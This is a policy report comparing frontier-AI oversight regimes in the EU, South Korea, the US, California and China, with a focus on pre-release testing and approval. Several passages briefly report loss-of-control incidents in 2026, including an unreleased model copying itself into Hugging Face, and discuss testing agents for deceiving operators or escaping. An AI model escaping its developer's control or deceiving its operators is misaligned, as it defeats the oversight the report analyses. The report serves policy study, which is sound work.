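The package mostly delays the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, finds that the package did not roll back anything already in force.

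The duties for systemic-risk models therefore survived, as did their August 2026 enforcement date. The threshold of 10^25 operations also survived, even though Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when advances in technology make that necessary. Under the omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A company like OpenAI thus answers to one office for both its models and its chatbot, which should spare it some duplication but adds to the workload of an already stretched regulator.

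### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its Article 32 requires the operator of a very large AI system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Korean statute leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which makes it easier to revise than New York's. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure and the same as in the American state laws. It also sets conditions on how advanced the system is and how widely it could cause harm. When the law took effect, officials said they knew of no system, Korean or foreign, that met all the conditions.

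As in Europe, separate duties apply to "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact.

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that neglects its risk assessment faces a fine only if it defies such an order, and the fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so fines are unlikely before 2027 except perhaps in grave cases.

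Such a fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and the order to stop matters much more. The Korean law is best understood as a framework that the government can tighten later. It gives officials a legal basis for asking questions, but it is not yet clear that it can change what a large developer does.

### Do the duties drive companies away?

Critics of the EU's approach argue that burdensome laws will lead companies to launch late in Europe or not at all. They can point to several late or withheld releases. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from European users and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones until the spring of 2025, and OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in the EU more than two months after its US launch.

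None of these delays is good evidence against the duty to evaluate, which did not apply until August 2025. Meta's dispute was largely about data protection and its use of people's posts for training, while Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Repealing Article 55 would leave both laws in place. The critics have a better argument about the rules' combined burden, since a company deciding whether to launch in Europe has to consider all of them, and each new one adds legal work and delay.

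Companies' behavior since the duties began is evidence against the prediction that they would leave the EU. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe five days after the duties took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Most leading American developers signed the Code, and Meta, which did not, still does business in Europe. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

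The record has gaps. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say which model versions are available in the EU, so outsiders can't easily compare European launches with American ones. Launch dates also don't show whether smaller companies chose to stay below 10^25 operations or whether investors put their money elsewhere. Developers have so far faced questions rather than penalties, and a company willing to answer questions might view Europe differently after its first fine or recall.

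## Proposals for government approval before release

European officials can order a company to recall a dangerous model, but usually only after people have begun to use it. Supporters of an approval system want officials to examine the model before release and block it if the company can't show it is safe enough. American legislators from both parties have proposed such systems since 2023, but Congress has enacted none. Some of the best-known proposals would require a government test but let the company release the model whatever the result.

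### Why supporters want officials to decide first

Supporters worry most about harm that nobody can undo. If hiring software rejects good applicants, a court can order compensation and the company can correct the software. Neither remedy helps much if someone has learned from a model how to spread a contagious disease, or if a model has copied itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this point to a plan that relies on liability and disclosure. Liability after a catastrophe does not reverse it, and publishing an evaluator's warning does not stop the release.

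Developers also keep the profit from releasing models quickly, while other people bear most of the risk. Imagine a company worth $500 billion that would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of spending three months on tests. Suppose the model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, and the tests would remove the danger. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the public would be better off if the company waited. But the company can't lose more than its value, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, and its shareholders gain from an immediate release. Tougher liability wouldn't change this, because a court can't collect money that the company doesn't have.

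A company that waits alone to release a model may fall behind its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in December that developers mostly neglect basic safety practices because "companies are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A rule that makes every developer wait removes that risk among companies selling in the same country. Some developers now ask for legal limits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027 (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*).

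Proposals for government approval before release assume that officials can recognise a dangerous model when they test it. If they can't, an approval system delays harmless models and gives harmful ones a government endorsement.

### The licensing debate of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought licensing to wide attention in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

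In July a paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, made the fuller argument. It identified three problems:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release.
- Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model they have released.
- Abilities spread quickly through theft, imitation or open publication.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a system of registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. They treated licensing as one option for enforcement, alongside a supervisor with power to impose penalties. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Another co-author, Gillian Hadfield, proposed a national register the same month.

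In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for regulating AI. Companies would need a licence from an independent body to develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage risks, look after its data properly and report incidents. These conditions dealt more with a company's practices than with the safety of any particular model.

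Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and would become impossible to enforce as training grew cheaper. As they expected, matching an older model has since become far cheaper. But the most capable models still come from a handful of companies, so a licensing body could find most of the relevant developers.

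### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires

The two senators asked for much less in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which they introduced in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the U.S. Energy Department, and officials would study licensing and report back.

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary may propose another definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. The secretary therefore cannot widen the law alone, and the threshold is about as hard to revise as New York's.

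Every covered developer must take part in the programme and, on request, give the secretary the material needed for it. That can include the system's code, training data, weights and design details. The registers proposed in 2023 and 2024 would have left the weights with the company. Testers who hold the weights can remove a model's safeguards and see what it does without them. But a thief who broke into the department could steal several companies' models at once. The bill makes the testing classified but sets no security standard for the weights.

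Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these two duties, and violators face daily fines. "Deploy" means giving people access outside the developer's custody, so the ban doesn't apply to internal use.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. Its testers would attack each model with the skill of a sophisticated criminal and look for signs of an "adverse AI incident", which includes weaponisation by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, deception and loss of control. The definition of loss of control is too broad to be useful as it stands, because it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

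The developer then receives a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no passing score and gives the secretary no power to refuse a release because of the report's findings. If the department found that Alder, the imaginary model, could help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer could still lawfully release it the next day. Officials could warn hospitals or the police, but they would have to use another law to stop the release.

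The bill could be stricter in practice because it doesn't define what taking part means or limit how long a test may last. An official could argue that a developer whose model is still under test has not finished taking part, and the developer would then have to wait. The bill sets no deadline for the official and creates no appeal procedure for the developer.

The secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the department must update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme must also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

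The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, reviewed the bill favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Its main criticism was that developers need not disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. Eight months later, copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face. The bill partly answers that criticism, because the secretary can request material from a covered developer that has released nothing, though the secretary would first have to know that the model existed.

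### The federal proposals of 2026

The break-ins of that summer revived the subject in Congress. Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar tried to write a joint bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Within a day the senators were disagreeing about how far it should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

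Other senators were also unsuccessful. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board and 45 days of government access to new models, but a Republican objection blocked the bill on 29 September. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

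In the House, Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, and the SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs once the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

The Senate negotiators never published their draft. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released six principles in October but no legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The table compares proposals whose testing arrangements are at least partly public, including OpenAI's plan and AB 1, a California bill.

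| Proposal | Form | Who tests | When | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Bill | Energy Department | No set period | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Unpublished draft | In dispute | Not announced | The federal government |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | The federal government |
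| Cantwell's principles | Principles only | Government and outside testers | Continuously | Undecided |
| California's AB 1 | Bill | The developer, overseen by evaluators whom the state assigns | Before internal use and before release | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| OpenAI's plan | Company proposal | CAISI | Before release, by a fixed deadline | Nobody |

Stan reports that the main dispute in the Senate talks was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges". Cantwell would use both. One of her committee's aides told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside firms might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. That division makes sense because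 the weapons tests depend on secrets that the government won't want to share widely. Khan questions whether the United States needs a private testing industry while it has only about five frontier developers. Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves.

Warner's proposal would allow 45 days, compared with 30 in the June executive order and 90 in the order's earlier drafts. The SAFE AI outline makes choosing the number of days less of a problem, because evaluators already working inside the company can start long before the planned release.

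The proposals differ most on the government's power to block models. Only MONITOR would require every developer to seek approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline would let officials intervene against a dangerous model. The Senate draft would have let the government block certain unsafe models, but Stan reports that its sponsors had not agreed on how much power to give the government. The draft would also have created a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cantwell's aide left enforcement to later negotiations.

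Under the Senate draft, a company could have challenged a decision in federal court. If the case took a year, winning would help the company little, since customers would have moved on to newer models by then. A court would also struggle to review a refusal based on classified tests, because the company might not be allowed to see the evidence against it. A workable law would need a fast court procedure and judges or lawyers cleared to read the test results.

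The negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws, which Cruz calls a "burgeoning patchwork", but S. 2938 contains no clause that would do this. Trahan has worked on both sides of this question. Besides the FRONTIER Act, she helped write the Great American AI Act, a draft with a three-year bar on certain state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

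### Two bills in California

California may act before Congress does. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, the state's safety-plan law. According to the sponsor's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), the bill would require every frontier developer to assess its models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and again before release. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would also have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company.

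According to Mowshowitz, the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the European figure. It would also require developers to report loss-of-control incidents of the kind seen in the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were in immediate danger, compared with 15 days and 24 hours under SB 53.

AB 1 would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so it is not a licensing bill. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could instead issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release. If Alder's developer began using the model internally in April, the model's assessment would be due by then, five months before the planned release. An evaluator who saw a serious danger could alert the state before the model was released.

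SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker, tries to control the pace of research. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then do three things:

- limit the computing power that goes into frontier research and development;
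- delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research;
- require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks.

Under the bill described in Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the government would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before issuing an order. Those steps should discourage hasty orders and would give a court findings to review.

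SB 27 addresses a danger that approval at release can't. If a model speeds up the work of building its successor, a company could become much more capable before it asks to sell anything. But the bill would require officials to decide how fast research may safely go, which is harder than judging a finished model. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could begin improving itself within a year. Someone who doubts that forecast still has Mowshowitz's original reason to withhold support.

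Some proposals are stricter than either bill. Mowshowitz also mentions SB 11, a proposed outright moratorium in California, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27, and the new legislature begins most of its work on 4 January. According to Newsweek, the three-year bar on state laws could conflict with the bills' rules on testing and controlling AI development if Congress adopted it as drafted.

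### OpenAI's plan and the missed deadline

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published the plan that Khan examines. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the plan would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release.

1. CAISI tests the model's abilities and safeguards and assesses the risk that remains.
2. It recommends changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments".
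3. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
4. If CAISI misses the legal deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and OpenAI's 2026 plan is closer to that later view. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

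Khan objects mainly to the deadline, because it makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. If developers submitted 15 models a year and CAISI could evaluate only ten, OpenAI's plan would allow five to be released before CAISI had finished with them. If the law made developers wait instead, the backlog would grow each year by five models, or six months of CAISI's work. Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a brief rush, but in this example only more staff would solve the problem. Experts are expensive because AI companies compete for them, and Khan doubts that the roughly $100 million a year implied by the Great American AI Act draft would be enough.

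An advantage of OpenAI's design, which Khan acknowledges, is that it avoids giving one government office control over what a company may publish. That power could be abused, and the June export controls on two Anthropic models showed how quickly an administration can force models offline. A right of appeal and a published standard would reduce this danger while keeping the power to block releases. OpenAI's plan removes the danger by giving up that power, which suits people who worry more about government abuse than about the models.

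OpenAI also wants Congress to turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law and then override the states. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop the tests that would replace them. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI can carry out the evaluations.

### How much delay is worth accepting?

A wait before release costs money and withholds a useful product from customers. Whether that is worthwhile can be written as a simple condition:

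p × q × H > c × d

A review justifies its delay if the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe, times the chance that the review would prevent it, times the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of the delay. Suppose each day's delay costs the company and its customers a total of $10 million, so that a 45-day wait costs $450 million. For harm of $1 billion, the figure at which California and New York call a risk catastrophic, the two chances multiplied together would have to exceed 45% to justify the wait. For harm of $1 trillion, about one chance in 2,200 would be enough.

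These figures are invented, but the comparison explains much of the disagreement. People who think AI might cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic can accept long delays even if the chance is small. People who expect failures more like a large industrial accident will prefer insurance and liability. Nobody can measure p well enough to settle the disagreement this way.

Legislators can reduce the harm from delaying a release without giving up the review. Officials could begin testing while the company is still training the model or working on its safeguards, so that only the last checks delay the release. The law could also let trusted organisations use a cyber model to repair their systems during the wait, as the June order does. Foreign competition is harder to deal with, because a Chinese developer can keep selling in the rest of the world while an American one waits.

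### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Opponents also fear that approval would entrench the leading companies. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, security staff and test reports over billions of dollars in sales, while a newcomer pays similar costs before earning anything. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" that a start-up encounters just as it reaches the frontier.

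How much an approval requirement would burden new companies depends on details that a bill's sponsors can change. S. 2938 has the government do the testing and charges no fee, which is cheaper for a new company than hiring an auditor. Small companies that stay below the threshold would pay nothing. A company able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably also afford the paperwork, but a long wait for approval could still ruin one that depends on a single model and has little cash. Officials could give such a company's model priority in the queue.

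AB 1 measures a company's size by its research spending, while New York's law uses revenue. A well-funded start-up with no sales would therefore be exempt from most of New York's rules but could fall under AB 1's strongest ones, which is better for safety but harder on the start-up.

Mowshowitz disputes the argument that the two California bills would entrench large companies. He says they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers. He is right about developers well below the frontier, but a proportional limit under SB 27 could still favour incumbents over a newcomer that reaches the frontier. If the state allowed companies to use 40% of their computing power for research, a company with a million chips and many customers could use 400,000 chips for research. A covered newcomer with 100,000 chips and no customers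 could use 40,000, and the other 60,000 might sit idle. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who likes other parts of the bill has doubts about limits of this kind. An absolute limit that applied only above a certain size would avoid this disadvantage to newcomers.

### What happens when an approved model changes?

Developers keep retraining a model and connecting it to new tools after release, so opponents argue that approving one version gives a false sense of safety. Requiring a new review after every change would be unworkable because many changes are trivial.

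OpenAI's plan calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but leaves legislators to set them. The 20% rule that McKernon and colleagues proposed for their register could serve as a starting point, provided officials compare each new version with the last one they evaluated. If each update raises a dangerous ability by 5%, comparing it only with the previous update would never trigger the rule. Compared with the last evaluated version, the ability is almost 22% greater after the fourth update, so the rule requires a new evaluation.

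Such a threshold still misses changes that don't affect the model's measured ability. If Alder's developer connected the model to a laboratory robot, its weights would stay the same but the risk might be much greater. An approval should therefore state which model, tools and safeguards it covers. Cantwell's continuous testing could catch some of these changes, and so could evaluators who work inside the company and hear about them in advance.

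Officials also need a way to act when they learn something new about a model they have already cleared. Anthropic's plan would let the government reverse a release, and AB 1 would let California suspend a model's use. S. 2938 would require a developer to keep answering the secretary's requests after release, but if new tests showed that the model was dangerous, the department could only write another report and could not reverse the release or suspend the model's use.

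## China's filing and testing system

Chinese officials have been holding back models since 2023, a power that American legislators are still debating. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must assess its safety and file it with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026. Reviewers look mainly at what a chatbot says, especially about politics, and much less at whether it could help someone build a weapon.

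### The official case for filing

Seven Chinese central government agencies jointly issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2023. The stated purpose is to help generative AI develop in a healthy way while protecting national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. The measures place "equal emphasis on development and security" and provide for "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the kind of service.

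The Interim Measures treat a company as the producer of whatever its chatbot generates, much as a publisher is responsible for its books. On that view, it makes sense to check a chatbot before it is released to millions of people. The company must prevent the chatbot from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, split the country, commit terrorism or hate an ethnic group. The company must also prevent discrimination and respect copyright, privacy and reputation.

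Western laws share several of these aims, but some of the Chinese rules, such as the ban on content that harms the nation's image, protect the government from its critics. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control was a central goal of all three Chinese regulations that rely on filing.

The duty to file covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning they can shape what many people think or move them to act together. In practice, this includes nearly every public chatbot and image generator. The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company or university develops and uses without offering it to the public. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies block it or take other technical measures against it.

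### Two procedures with similar names

China's algorithm registry began in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and was designed for recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or products a person sees. A company had to file within ten working days of starting its service, so the filing could not serve as permission to launch. The regulator published the first 30 entries that August, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Later that year, new rules extended the registry to software that generates text, images and sound.

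The Interim Measures of 2023 only repeat the duty to assess a service's security and file its algorithm, but in practice regulators built a second, much harder procedure for generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, describes this procedure using official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. The lawyers describe a "dual registration system" in which the old filing is largely a formality, while the new one lets officials test the model themselves before launch.

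Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan in cases where a company launches a public chatbot on its own model. Although the law calls the procedure a filing, a company needs officials' approval if it can't launch until they accept its filing.

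### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has retrained an existing model to make a chatbot called Willow, which is ready in January. It goes through these stages:

1. **Algorithm registry.** The company reports its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and the results of a self-assessment.
2. **Safety self-assessment.** It tests Willow and the training data against a national standard. It may hire an outside firm for this, but almost no company does.
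3. **Documents.** It submits its assessment report, user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions, along with the rules it gives to the people who label training data.
4. **Official tests.** It creates accounts through which the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration can try Willow. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
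5. **Publication.** Once the national office accepts the filing, Willow joins the public list. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

Accounts differ on what happens in the fourth stage. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that these offices only forward the documents to the national office. Some lawyers believed that outside agencies do the testing. The regulator doesn't publish the questions its testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that controlling content is the top priority.

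*China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025, puts the typical wait at two to five months, so Willow would launch between March and June. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, gives three to six months. Both ranges are longer than the 45 days of government access that Senator Warner proposed for American models.

Services that call an already filed model without changing it can take a lighter route. If the Hangzhou company had built Willow this way, the local office would have registered it, typically in two to three months. By the end of October 2026, 955 applications had used this route, 224 of them new in September and October, compared with 133 new ones through the full filing in those months. The lighter route saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times, but they can miss dangers that come from a new use.

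If Willow produces illegal content after launch, the company must remove it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Inspectors can also ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

### What the national standard measures

The tests in the second stage come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It was developed from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, usually cited as TC260-003. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the final version. The standard is recommended, so it does not bind companies by itself, but applications that do not follow it are unlikely to succeed.

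The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them, and update the questions every month.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
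| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless medical answers | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses the subjects of the remaining 870.

The company also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without it, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

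The table applies the main tests to two imaginary versions of Willow.

| Test | Sample, at least | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 92% | 91% |
| The same, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 93% | 92% |
| Refusals where the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | 99% | 96% |
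| Refusals where the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Acceptable training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% | 97% | 97% |
| The same, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% | 99% | 99% |

The first version fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, more than the limit of 15. The company then retrains Willow to be less cautious. The second version refuses only 9 of those questions and meets every requirement, although it answers 12 of the 300 questions it should refuse, up from 3.

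The 90% pass mark, which allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, is less lenient than it sounds because the standard applies it to the model's raw output. The company must also add other protections, such as checking what users type and suspending those who repeatedly enter illegal content.

Meeting the standard may still not be enough. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often want higher scores. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. An office that held applicants to those figures would send the second version of Willow back.

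The standard also relies heavily on companies being honest, because they write the questions, run the tests and report the scores. A company could hide forbidden training data, and officials who test only the finished chatbot would struggle to detect it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models (CSET, 2025).

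### How many services get through

The number of filed services grew from 190 in August 2024, according to Bit Wise, to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Regulators accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

The regulator publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily rejected the rest, since 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

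The Interim Measures mostly rely on older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information to penalise violations. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the fault. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which is probably the penalty a company with millions of users fears most.

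The figures show that a government can run a pre-launch procedure for hundreds of products a year, but they are partly the result of financial incentives. Many local governments pay companies for each filing, usually between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000), and Qian warns that some filings may reflect these rewards more than technical progress. Without such payments, American and European companies would probably be less welcoming of a filing duty.

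### Did filing slow Chinese AI down?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that DeepSeek-R1 had put Chinese models at the global frontier. The model was released in early 2025, less than two years after the filing rules took effect. DeepSeek was among the 346 services that had completed filing by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). China's experience counts against the strongest form of what US opponents of approval predict, which is that government review would make a country lose its place at the frontier.

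However, the filing system mostly doesn't review each new model. Qian found that it records families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and later versions generally don't appear. The national standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important". A developer that has filed once can therefore improve its model many times without another wait of several months. An American rule that delayed every new frontier model would be much more burdensome.

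The system may also have drawbacks that the totals don't show. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may concentrate on business customers or launch abroad first while they wait. Nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules, so the record shows only that filing and rapid progress are compatible.

The regulator's capacity is another reason for caution. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering full reviews for high-risk models only. It has since accepted many more services, but checking a chatbot's answers takes fairly little work, and the company does most of it. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes rarer skills and more time, so a regulator that can handle 50 chatbots a month might manage far fewer such tests.

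### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

TC260-003, the 2024 predecessor of the standard, told developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for these dangers, and the draft national standard dropped the passage three months later. The final version lists 31 risks but does not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control among them.

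Some dangerous answers would still count as violations. Instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under terrorism or harm to health, and a careful company might include a question about them. But such questions would have little effect on the score. If 20 of a company's 2,000 questions concern harm to health, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point and could easily pass.

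The standard's cybersecurity requirements are mostly meant to protect the model from attackers. Companies must look for hidden backdoors in the model and watch for malicious inputs, but they don't have to measure whether the model could break into someone else's computer. None of the standard's tests involves giving the model tools and observing what it does with them, which testers would have to do to check for loss of control.

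The method is also too weak to detect these dangers. Bit Wise points out that the tests don't require red teaming (adversarial testing). A model that refuses a plain question about nerve agents may still answer someone who asks more cleverly. Refusals are even weaker evidence of safety when a developer publishes the weights, as many Chinese companies do, because users can train the model to stop refusing.

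If the developer of Alder, the imaginary American model, applied for a Chinese filing, Alder could pass by refusing to discuss nerve agents. The question bank would not detect its tendency to break into hospital databases. The system would not cover Alder's months of internal use, or a research model like the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

Officials keep their own tests secret, so outsiders can't rule out that they ask harder questions than the standard requires. But a place on the Chinese list is still weak evidence that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) compares the Chinese system with Washington's. Both governments want to see models early, but CAISI looks for dangers to national security, while the Chinese system is closely tied to control of information.

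### The law announced in November 2026

China has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. The agency had made a similar promise in July. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

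Wang's reasons went beyond political content. In remarks in Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026), Wang mentioned the year's AI safety incidents around the world and called on countries to develop standards together and warn one another of vulnerabilities.

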